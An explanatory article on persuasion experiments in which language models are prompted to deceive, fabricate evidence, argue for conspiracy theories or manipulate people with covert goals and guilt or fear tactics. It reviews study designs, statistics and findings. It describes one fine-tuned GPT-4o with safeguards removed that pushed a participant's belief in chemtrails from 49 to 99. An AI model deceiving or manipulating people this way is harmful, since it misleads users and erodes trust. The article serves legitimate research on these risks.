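# Persuasion experiments in which language models are instructed to deceive or manipulate

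## What the experiments compare and how they measure it

In these randomised trials, researchers tell a language model how to influence people and then measure how far those people's beliefs or choices move. Sometimes they tell the model only to be convincing. In other trials they tell it to invent evidence, argue for something untrue, conceal its aim, or play on a person's guilt and fear. They want to find out how much such instructions add to the influence the model would have had anyway.

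A language model is a program trained on hundreds of billions of words or more to predict how people use language. Further training, known as post-training, makes it answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that people use through a chat window. Whoever sets up a chatbot can also give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that it receives before the conversation begins and that the person chatting does not see. In these experiments the system prompt is the treatment. Two participants may discuss the same topic with the same model on identical screens, with only the system prompt differing between their conversations.

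### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion here means any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and counts as a form of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the field, both relate the terms this way. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) instead limits "persuasion" to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The broader definition suits experiments better, because a model instructed to change someone's mind is likely to mix sound and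 unsound arguments, and a belief scale measures only their combined effect.

It is not always clear where manipulation begins. Suppose a model arguing against a medicine tells a participant that the drug doubles the risk of a dangerous blood clot. This is true, but the model omits that the risk rises only from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. One could say that the participant has received relevant evidence, or that the model has used a fact to frighten her into a false impression of the danger. On the second description, the model is paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Researchers' counts of manipulative messages therefore depend on where they choose to draw the line.

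The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply, since scholars disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen count any induced false belief as deception, even one caused by an accidental error, and reserve "strategic deception" for falsehoods that depend on instructions or rewards. An experiment with a deceptive system prompt avoids much of this dispute because the researcher writes the intention into the prompt. Comparing these conversations with a second group that lacks the instruction shows whether the instruction had an effect.

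Models told only to persuade still make accidental errors, so an ordinary persuasion condition is not the same as an honest one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about British politics with almost 77,000 people. They found that 19% of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate, although only one of the many conditions told models to fabricate.

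### A typical trial

The simplest design measures people's support for a claim before and after they read an argument for it. In its April 2024 post *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described asking people to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7, on topics such as the regulation of emotional AI companions. They then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim and rated their support again. The argument's score was the change in rating, averaged over three readers.

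Later trials mostly replace the text with a conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it on a slider from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They were randomly assigned to an arm (one of the trial's conditions), chatted with a model until they had sent ten messages or chose to stop, and then rated the theory again. If the model had tried to convince them of the theory, they were then told that they had probably read false claims, had a second conversation in which another copy of a model rebutted those claims, and gave a third rating.

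Moving a slider has no consequences for participants, and Anthropic noted that some may report a bigger change than they feel, to seem persuadable or to follow instructions properly. Some researchers therefore add a choice involving money. Akbulut and colleagues promised participants a bonus and, after the second rating, let them use it. Depending on the topic, participants could donate to a campaign group that shared the opinion they had just stated, stake money on an investment plan, or pay for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned in a debriefing at the end. Such a choice is a stronger test of belief than a slider, although the sums are a few dollars at most.

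All these designs rely on random assignment, which makes the people in one arm resemble those in another on average. Apart from chance, any difference in how much they are swayed must then come from differences in how the arms were treated. That difference is less informative when the researchers changed several things at once, because any of them could have caused it.

### The kinds of instruction

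The mildest instruction is to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model a position to defend and one of eight prompts chosen at random, none of which included an instruction to be dishonest. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. Most of the others added a method, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or supplying many facts.

Some experiments go further and allow the model to invent facts. Anthropic had its models write arguments for the same claims under four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, one for the writing of an expert persuader, and one for logical reasoning, while the last allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources. A model given this permission may not use it. In one arm, Hackenburg and colleagues instead told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information.

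Telling a model to argue for a falsehood changes the conclusion it argues for as well as how it argues. Costello and colleagues had models argue that the participant's conspiracy theory was true, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of those theories false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned the model an answer to a question, told it to defend that answer whether or not it was correct, and allowed it to lie.

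In experiments with a hidden goal, the model steers the participant towards an outcome without saying so. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave a conversational agent an incentive that participants heard about only in the debriefing. A model can pursue such a goal fairly honestly, apart from concealing it. One arm of the Google DeepMind study gave the model a covert aim but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Another arm kept the covert aim and added named tactics of emotional and social pressure.

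Finally, researchers can give the model a role, such as a salesperson, a partisan or a fraudster. The instruction is short and specifies little about method, so the model fills in the behaviour from what its training text contains about such people. This makes it hard to determine exactly what the model was instructed to do.

Prompts usually combine more than one kind of instruction. The prompt in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* told the model to act as a researcher's accomplice, allowed it to lie and asked it to build rapport. Costello and colleagues told the model to argue for a false claim, allowed it to invent evidence and ordered it to argue as a confident expert. If participants shift a lot in response to such a prompt, the result does not show which instruction caused the shift.

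### The instruction effect

The quantity that isolates an instruction is the instruction effect:

instruction effect = shift in the instructed arm − shift produced by the same model, with the same target belief, without that instruction

In an invented trial with three arms, participants rate a claim twice on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who have no persuasive conversation drift by 1 point between the ratings. Those who talk to a model with an ordinary persuasion prompt move 9 points towards its position, and those who talk to the same model with a prompt telling it to deceive move 11 points. The persuasion effect of the deceptive arm is 11 − 1 = 10, and the instruction effect is 11 − 9 = 2. A journalist could truthfully report that an AI told to deceive people shifted their beliefs by 10 points, but readers would probably attribute the whole shift to deception, even though the ordinary prompt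 produced a shift of 8 points. The drift cancels out of the instruction effect, since (11 − 1) − (9 − 1) is also 2. A trial can therefore estimate what the instruction adds without an untreated group, as long as it includes the arm with the ordinary prompt.

Many published comparisons lack the arm with the milder prompt or emphasise a different arm. Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group that had no persuasive conversation for most of their estimates. Comparing against such a group measures the combined effect of the topic, the model, the ten minutes of attention and the prompt.

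Comparing a manipulative chatbot with static text changes the format along with the instruction. The same researchers found that a conversation moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5. The format can therefore have a larger effect than an instruction that adds 2 points. If a model told to manipulate people is more persuasive than static text, the whole difference may come from its ability to reply.

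Comparisons with human persuaders have a similar weakness. Anthropic compared the models' arguments with arguments written by people, and paid a bonus to the people who wrote the most convincing ones. This is a sensible way to test whether a model writes as persuasively as an ordinary person. But people and models differ in speed, knowledge and fluency, so if a model told to lie is more persuasive than a human writer, it might have been more persuasive even without lying.

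Comparing two opposite assignments does not isolate the effect of the instruction either. Costello and colleagues included no untreated group, because earlier trials of the same design had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. Their main contrast tests whether truth has an advantage, by comparing a model arguing for a conspiracy theory with one arguing that it is false, both allowed to make things up. Their second and third experiments come closer to measuring the instruction's effect. Both used standard GPT-4o to argue for the same sort of theory, but the second allowed it to invent claims and the third told it to use only accurate ones. But the researchers recruited the two samples separately, and the later one was on average eleven years younger. Age did not predict susceptibility in their data, so the mismatch may matter little, but randomising people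 between the two prompts would have removed the doubt.

Each kind of instruction needs its own milder arm:

| Instruction under test | Arm that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Persuade | The same model discussing the same topic with no side to defend |
| Persuade, with freedom to invent facts | The same persuasion task without that freedom |
| Argue for a falsehood | No exact match, since the target belief itself changes; an added tactic needs an arm that argues for the same falsehood without it |
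| Pursue a hidden goal honestly | The same goal, announced to the participant |
| Pursue a hidden goal with named tactics | The same hidden goal without the tactics |
| Play a role | The same goal without the role |

### Attempts and successes

A trial can also measure what the model does, whatever becomes of the participant. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues, that is, identifiable tactics in a message:

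- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the participant
- sowing doubt about the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The cue rate is the share of a model's messages that contain at least one such cue. If 30 of 100 messages do, the rate is 30%, regardless of how many cues each message contains.

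The researchers used another language model to label the messages because reading every one by hand would take too long. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clear-cut examples labelled by outside experts, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a set weighted towards difficult cases. That much error could account for small differences in cue rate between arms, but probably not large ones.

The second measure, efficacy, is how far people's beliefs or actions change. A model that pleads and scolds in every message has a cue rate of 100% but may still convince nobody. A model may also convince many people with a cue rate of zero by citing an invented statistic, because made-up evidence is not among the eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues use the cue rate as a proxy for the wrong done by the attempt itself, which is wrong even if it fails, and efficacy as a proxy for harm in the outcome. They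 call the latter "persuasive" efficacy because it does not distinguish beliefs changed by good arguments from those changed by bad ones.

### Points, percentages and odds ratios

Most studies report belief change in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and some, including the British one, call these percentage points. Simon compares a 10-point shift to a person who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks with the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring wine. An average shift of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move at all.

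Expressing one effect as a percentage of another causes more confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the prompt calling for many facts was 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt. The two effects were 10.60 and 8.34 points, a gap of about 2.3 points. Both descriptions are correct, but 27% sounds much larger. These results also show that the invented example above is realistic in size, although the instruction added here was to provide information, not to deceive.

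Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone donated, usually appear as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one arm by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. One outcome in the finance task of Akbulut and colleagues was whether people moved at least half the remaining distance towards the investment they already leaned to. Of those who only read information cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds were 0.72 (269 to 376) when the model had only a covert goal, and 0.96 (316 to 328) when it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Compared with the cards, the odds ratios are 3.53 and 4.76. The odds ratio between the two chat arms, which measures the effect of the instruction to use those tactics, is about 1.35. The shares of people who moved that far were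 17%, 42% and 49%, so the instruction added 7 percentage points.

When an outcome rises from 17% to 42%, it becomes about two and a half times as likely, but the odds ratio is 3.53. The gap between the two measures widens as outcomes become more common. Odds ratios also depend on the comparison group. In the same study's health task, 59% of people in the manipulative-prompt group strengthened their leaning, more than in finance, but the odds ratio was only 1.04 because 58% of the card readers did so too.

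Converting a scale to a yes-or-no outcome also loses information. If the outcome is whether a participant crosses the midpoint, a shift from 48 to 52 counts as a success for the model, while a shift from 10 to 45 counts as a failure.

### How many participants a comparison needs

An instruction effect is a difference between two groups that have both been persuaded, so it tends to be small, and small differences take large samples to detect. Let σ² be the variance of individual shifts, n the number of people in each arm, and d the true difference between the arms. Each arm's average has variance σ²/n. The difference between the two independent averages, which estimates d, has variance 2σ²/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is σ√(2/n).

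By convention researchers call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which chance alone produces 5% of the time. They also want a good probability of reaching that threshold when the effect is real. This probability is the power of the study, and the customary target is 80%. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, the true difference has to sit 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting d = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

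n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

A standard deviation of 25 points is a reasonable assumption on a scale from 0 to 100. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a chat, found standard deviations in belief shifts of 25.00 points without the interface and 22.59 with it. With a standard deviation of 25, and so a variance of 625, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 15.7 × 625 / 100, or about 98 people per arm. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 15.7 × 625 / 4, or about 2,450 per arm, which is 25 times as many people for an effect a fifth of the size. The lower standard deviation reduces the second figure to about 2,000, and the common practice of adjusting statistically for people's first ratings reduces it further, but detecting 2 points still takes far more people than detecting 10.

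So a trial large enough to show that a model persuades can be far too small to show what an instruction adds. Suppose researchers run the invented trial with 98 people per arm. They have an 80% chance of detecting a persuasion effect of 10 points, but only about a 9% chance of detecting the instruction effect of 2 points. They will usually report no significant difference between the deceptive and the ordinary prompt, and a careless reader will conclude that deception adds nothing. A significant result would also be misleading, because with samples of that size an observed difference has to reach 7 points to count as significant, which is more than three times the true effect.

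Costello and colleagues report, for each null result, the largest difference that the data leave plausible. In their first experiment, with 1,092 participants, the gap between promoting and debunking a conspiracy theory was 1.53 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to 4.01. A gap of more than about 4 points is therefore unlikely, but one of 2 points is entirely possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of an instruction to fabricate more precisely. The model given that instruction moved people 0.73 points less than the same model did with the ordinary fact-giving prompt (p = .157), which implies a standard error of about half a point and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.7 to 0.3. For that model and that pair of prompts, the data are evidence against even a half-point gain from the instruction to fabricate. A trial with a hundred people per arm could not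 have shown this.

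## Allowing the model to invent evidence

Contestable questions, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions, have real evidence on both sides. A model can argue for either answer without making anything up, so permission to invent evidence may not make it more persuasive.

Allowing a model to invent evidence might make it more persuasive in two ways. The falsehood hypothesis is that false claims persuade better than true ones, claim for claim, because the model can make an invented statistic as striking as the argument needs. The quantity hypothesis is that the permission leads the model to cite more statistics, and people respond to the number of apparent facts whether or not they are true. In that case, a model that knew enough could persuade just as well honestly. A rule against lying would therefore be a useful safeguard if the model depends on falsehoods, but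 would do little if it depends on volume and has plenty of true material.

### Written arguments

In an early test published in 2024, Anthropic researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected people not to hold firm opinions, including online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. They compiled 56 claims, one supporting and one opposing for each topic. Five versions of Claude wrote arguments for these claims under the four prompts, and 3,832 people took part in the study. To check that ratings did not rise on their own, the researchers also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and those ratings hardly moved.

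The deceptive prompt, which allowed the model to invent evidence, was the most persuasive overall. Logical reasoning and evidence, accurate or not, worked better than rhetorical and emotional language. Anthropic's explanation was that people may accept what they read without checking it.

The deceptive prompt's success is weaker support for the falsehood hypothesis than it first appears. It was the only one of the four prompts that referred to facts, statistics or sources, so it strongly encouraged the model to include evidence as well as allowing it to invent some. Its arguments may have won because they contained more evidence, whether or not that evidence was true. Anthropic reported no count of claims or fact-check that would separate the two explanations, and did not report how often the models invented evidence.

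The size of the advantage is also unclear. Anthropic showed the scores for each prompt only in a chart, and the significance tests it described compare models and human writers, not prompts. If each of the 5 models wrote one argument for each of the 56 claims under each prompt, and three readers rated each argument, then every prompt received 840 ratings, or 168 per model. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point, so a standard deviation of 1 point is a reasonable guess. The usual power calculation then gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 points between two prompts on the seven-point scale, or 0.31 points for a single model. These figures are optimistic, because three ratings of the same argument are not three independent tests of the prompt. Anthropic also found that the prompts worked differently for different models, which makes an overall ranking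 less informative.

The same averaging affects the study's main result. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored slightly below the human writers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each model's score is an average over all four prompts, so a quarter of the arguments behind it were written with permission to invent evidence. The human writers were told only which side to defend and how long to write, but some of them may have invented evidence too.

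Another limit of trials that use fixed written arguments is that readers cannot ask where a statistic comes from. In a conversation they can, which might expose an invented statistic or might lead the model to invent a source too. These trials cannot show which happens more often.

### Prompts that add facts to a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in conversations about 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. One position was that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. As in Anthropic's study, an honest advocate could find something true to say in favor of nearly every position.

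The prompt calling for facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight. The table shows how many points more or less persuasive each prompt was than the basic one, and its information density, the number of checkable factual claims the model made per conversation. The density figures come from the third of the three experiments, which used only commercial models.

| Method in the prompt | Effect relative to basic prompt, all experiments | Effect relative to basic prompt, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
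|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the methods | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debating rhetoric | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| What other people think | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| None (basic prompt) | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

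In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens, and only later offers reasons to reconsider. Both this technique and the appeal to moral values did significantly worse than giving the model no method. The result may not hold when people use the technique. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a listener may find a model less empathic than a human canvasser. The conversations also averaged only seven turns, which left little time for argument after the listening. The models do seem to have tried the methods in their prompts. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations for the presence of each method, the method in the prompt always scored highest, although no human checked the grades.

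Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of attitude change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Counting claims takes some judgement, so the researchers also asked participants how much they felt they had learned. That rating had a stronger correlation with persuasion, 0.90.

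The researchers then extended the analysis from prompts to every combination of model, training method, prompt and personalisation in the project. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across these combinations, and for 75% among models that had only their developers' post-training.

These results don't quite prove that the claims themselves persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and the prompt for facts also has the model explain complicated matters simply, answer common misconceptions and avoid emotional appeals. Some results also fit poorly with the hypothesis that more claims persuade more. In the third experiment, the prompt about what other people think produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded less. In the first conversation of the first experiment, where most of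 the models were small and open, the prompt for debating rhetoric persuaded more than the prompt for facts (1.97 points above the basic prompt, compared with 1.41), although it produced fewer claims per conversation (about 6, compared with 9). The content of the claims and how the model uses them evidently matter.

### More claims and more errors

Models' claims became less accurate under the prompt for facts, even though it did not tell them to invent anything. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the truth of each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average rating of two professional fact-checkers. The next table gives the results of the third experiment, with the prompt for facts first in each pair and the average of the other prompts second.

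| Model | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.9 / 2.9 | 84% / 90% | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 27.8 / 9.4 | 62% / 78% | 15.4 / 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 / 8.3 | 72% / 82% | 15.5 / 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 / 13.0 | 45% / 73% | 11.8 / 9.0 |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate under this prompt. Accuracy may have fallen because the prompt calls for facts the listener is unlikely to know, and a model probably recalls obscure facts less reliably than familiar ones. The last two columns alone don't establish that the falsehoods made the models more persuasive.

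Comparing the models makes it less likely that falsehoods are especially persuasive. Under the prompt for facts, Grok-3 made about 19 false claims per conversation and GPT-4.5 made about 6, estimated by multiplying the number of claims by the share rated inaccurate. Yet GPT-4.5 moved people 3.7 points further. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

The same problem arises with the most persuasive conversations in the project. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, prompt, training and personalisation would persuade best, then checked how they had performed. Conversations using these combinations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. False claims rose from roughly 1 per conversation to nearly 7, but true ones also rose, from under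 5 to almost 16, so either increase could explain the additional persuasion.

### Telling a model to fabricate

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the Llama model they had told to fabricate with the same model under the ordinary prompt for facts. This separates the effect of permission to invent evidence from the effect of encouragement to cite it, which Anthropic's comparison does not do.

Persuasion did not increase, which the researchers took as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasive prompting rather than a cause of its success.

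The arm is a weak test of the falsehood hypothesis, though, because the instruction hardly changed how much of what the model said was false. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 4.29), and about 73% of the model's claims were still accurate. Conversations under the prompt for facts in this experiment contained about nine claims. If the fabricating arm had a similar number, the instruction added about 0.23 false claims per conversation, or one for every four or five participants. Even if a false claim moved people a full point further than a true one, which is more than three times the estimated effect of an average claim, the arm would have gained only about 0.2 points, less than half the standard error of the comparison. Telling this model to fabricate did not help, but the trial provides little evidence about how persuasive a model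 that fabricated freely could be.

Nobody knows why the instruction had so little effect on accuracy. Outright refusal is not the most likely explanation, because the researchers had removed refusals from the examples they used to train the model for conversation. The model may have ignored the instruction, or found enough true material that it did not need to invent any. It may also have invented details that the automated fact-checker could not recognise as false.

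### Whether false claims persuade more than true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues had another way to approach the question, which did not depend on a model obeying an order to lie. Accuracy varied a good deal between the conditions of their experiments, so they could ask whether conditions with more false claims persuaded more people than other conditions with the same total number of claims. For every condition they fitted

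average attitude change = a + b × (number of claims) + c × (number of inaccurate claims)

Here b is the gain from one more accurate claim, and c is the additional gain if that claim is inaccurate, so an inaccurate claim adds b + c. Under the falsehood hypothesis, c should be positive. If only the number of apparent facts matters, b should be positive and c close to zero.

| Experiment | b | c (95% confidence interval) | b + c |
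|---|---|---|---|
| First, first conversation | 1.21 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) | −2.24 |
| First, second conversation | 0.43 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.49 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.31 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) | 0.01 |

All four estimates of c are negative, two of them significantly. Taken literally, the third experiment implies that an accurate claim adds about 0.3 points and an inaccurate one adds almost nothing.

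That reading would be too strong, because the researchers did not randomise whether claims were true, and a condition can produce many errors for reasons that also make it unpersuasive. The first row is probably an example. The models in that experiment ranged from tiny to very large. Only 40% of the smallest model's claims were rated accurate, and it moved people by about 1 point. If a model both argues poorly and gets facts wrong, errors will appear to harm persuasion even if listeners never notice them. The interval in the second row is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

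Still, the confounding would have to be strong to hide a real advantage for falsehoods. The upper end of the interval for the extra persuasive effect of an inaccurate claim is 0.18 points in the second experiment and below zero in the third. Further training the models on successful conversations also raised the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points while leaving persuasion about the same.

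### Taking the facts away

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's persuasiveness depends on apparent facts. The study covered election candidates in three countries and a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. When the researchers barred a model from using facts and evidence, its persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

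*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary that discusses both projects, treats this as the inverse of the test by Hackenburg and colleagues, who made models more persuasive by asking them for more facts. The agreement between the two results is valuable because adding facts and removing them have different side effects. A prompt for evidence may make a model sound more authoritative, and a ban on evidence may make it sound evasive, especially when someone asks it to support a claim it has just made. If the number of facts did not matter, both side effects would have to be large and, by coincidence, both make facts look persuasive.

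However, the ban does not settle the falsehood hypothesis, because it removes true and false claims together. In the British experiments, deep canvassing used only a couple of checkable claims per conversation but still moved people by about 6.8 points, nearly two-thirds of the effect of the prompt for facts. People apparently also respond to reasons that contain no checkable fact, or to the conversation itself.

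Lin and colleagues found inaccuracies too, and in all three countries the models made more of them when they argued for candidates on the political right. Vargiu and Nai (2025) drew attention to this imbalance in their *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They add that the errors appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). This complicates any comparison between an honest arm and a deceptive one, because what participants read in the two arms may differ far less than the labels suggest. A model told to be truthful still makes some false claims, and the Llama result suggests that telling a model to fabricate does not make most of its claims false.

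Some reports of these studies went further than the data. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* claimed in its subheading that AIs are equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie. Equal persuasiveness would follow naturally from the quantity hypothesis, but failing to find that errors help does not show that truth and lies are equally persuasive. To show that, researchers would have to give people truthful and untruthful versions of the same case and establish that any difference between their effects is small.

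### Why quantity is the better explanation

The evidence favours the quantity hypothesis, at least for political questions on which both sides have real facts to cite. Models were more persuasive when asked for facts, and one model was less persuasive when forbidden to use them. Nothing in the British data suggests that false claims persuade more than true ones. Anthropic's result also fits this hypothesis, because its deceptive prompt beat three prompts that didn't mention facts, statistics or sources. Hackenburg and colleagues found no advantage for fabrication when they compared it with a prompt that already asked for evidence.

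The two studies may also have reached different results because Claude used its permission to invent much more freely than Llama followed its order. Or invention may be more useful in a 250-word text than in a conversation, because the text has room for only a few claims, each of which has to be as strong as possible, while the conversation has room for twenty. None of the three projects ran a decisive experiment, which would fix the number of claims and randomise their truth, for instance by showing half the participants real figures and the other half exaggerated ones in otherwise identical messages.

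Even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, a model might still gain from inventing evidence when it runs out of true claims that support its side. That is unlikely to happen often in an argument about net zero or the regulation of AI companions, but much more likely when the position itself is false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of the study by Costello and colleagues, models that had to keep to accurate claims raised belief in conspiracy theories by about a third as much as models without that constraint.

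## Instructing the model to argue for something false

Allowing a model to invent evidence is a separate treatment from instructing it to defend a falsehood. A model that makes up a statistic about net zero uses false evidence on an open question. If a model argues that NASA faked the moon landings, its conclusion is false, and it misleads its listener even if every sentence it writes is accurate. The table shows the four combinations.

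| | True or open conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | Honest argument | Paltering |
| Invented claims | Fabrication in support of a defensible position | Fabrication in support of a falsehood |

Researchers can test whether truth has an advantage by comparing how well the same model persuades when it argues for true and false conclusions. There is good reason to expect an advantage, since people tend to find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, and true positions usually have more and better evidence behind them. But someone in a chat can rarely check a claim on the spot, so a model that is free to invent evidence can make the false side's evidence look just as strong. It might even look stronger, because the model can write an invented document to fit the argument exactly.

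### One theory argued both ways

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* covers three experiments with 2,724 Americans, each of whom had named a theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against that theory. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had further trained to almost never refuse. The second used the standard model with the same prompts. The third added a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate claims. The table gives average changes in belief on the 0-to-100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

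| Model | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 (12.3 to 15.1) | −12.1 (−14.2 to −10.2) |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 (10.4 to 13.5) | −12.9 (−15.0 to −10.8) |
| Standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint | 818 | +4.8 (2.8 to 6.9) | −11.2 (−13.5 to −9.0) |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in the theories roughly as much as it lowered it, and the difference was not significant in either. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for the theories as readily as the modified one and almost as persuasively.

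One participant in the first experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model endorsed the theory in its first message, citing classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. It then discussed damage to health and the environment, and echoed the participant's growing outrage. The participant's belief rating rose from 49 to 99, and their last messages called on everyone to stand up and demand change. Few conversations had such a large effect, but the average effect was similar across different subjects. Belief in theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy rose by 13.8 points when the model argued for them and fell by 14.3 when it argued against them. For theories about COVID-19, belief rose by 20.5 points and fell by 17.5. Arguing for one theory also slightly raised belief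 in others that the conversation had not discussed, while debunking lowered it.

This symmetry was found among people with no settled view. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone whose first rating was near either end of the scale, which removed most of the advantage that truth has outside the laboratory, where many people already know that a claim is false. Their experiment therefore tested whether the conversation itself wins more people over to a true position than to a false one. Participants had also picked a theory they half believed, which may have made it a little easier for the model to promote that theory.

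### Small shifts and large ones

In the first experiment, the average change was the same size in both groups, but its distribution differed. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Shifts of 10 or 20 points were more common among those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while the debunking model persuaded a smaller number to give it up more completely. If so, arguing for the truth may be more effective at producing the changes of mind that matter most.

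The scale accounts for at least part of the difference. People in the debunking arm began at 55 on average, and random assignment should have put the other arm at about the same level. Someone who starts at 55 has to reach 95, close to certainty, to rise 40 points, but only has to drop to 15 to fall 40. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the data. The difference is more a reason to run another experiment, with people who start at exactly 50 or with an outcome that has no ceiling, than evidence that truth has an advantage.

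### How much of the false case was false

A language model connected to a search engine rated the accuracy of 95,705 claims from the three experiments on a scale from 0 to 100. Conversations contained about 40 claims on average.

| Model | Average accuracy, arguing for the theory | Average accuracy, arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 70 | 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 77 | 89 |
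| Standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint | 90 | 91 |

Even when allowed to lie, the model supported the conspiracy theories mostly with claims that the fact-checker considered accurate. In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims in favour of a theory scored below 40, or about eight in a conversation of average length. Of the debunking claims, 10.0% scored below 40, or about four per conversation. Even four is surprising, because the debunking model was usually arguing for the truth. The debunking prompt also allowed the model to make things up, though some of the errors were probably accidental.

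These averages barely reflect how important each false claim was to the argument. A conversation about the Kennedy assassination might contain thirty accurate details about Dallas in 1963 and one invented confession. The fact-checker would give it a high score, although the confession might be the main reason the participant was persuaded.

### Requiring accurate claims

The truth constraint provides a better test of how much the false claims contributed. The researchers added it to both prompts, so its effect on each side is the shift without the constraint minus the shift with it:

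false side: 11.9 − 4.8 = 7.1 points

true side: 12.9 − 11.2 = 1.7 points

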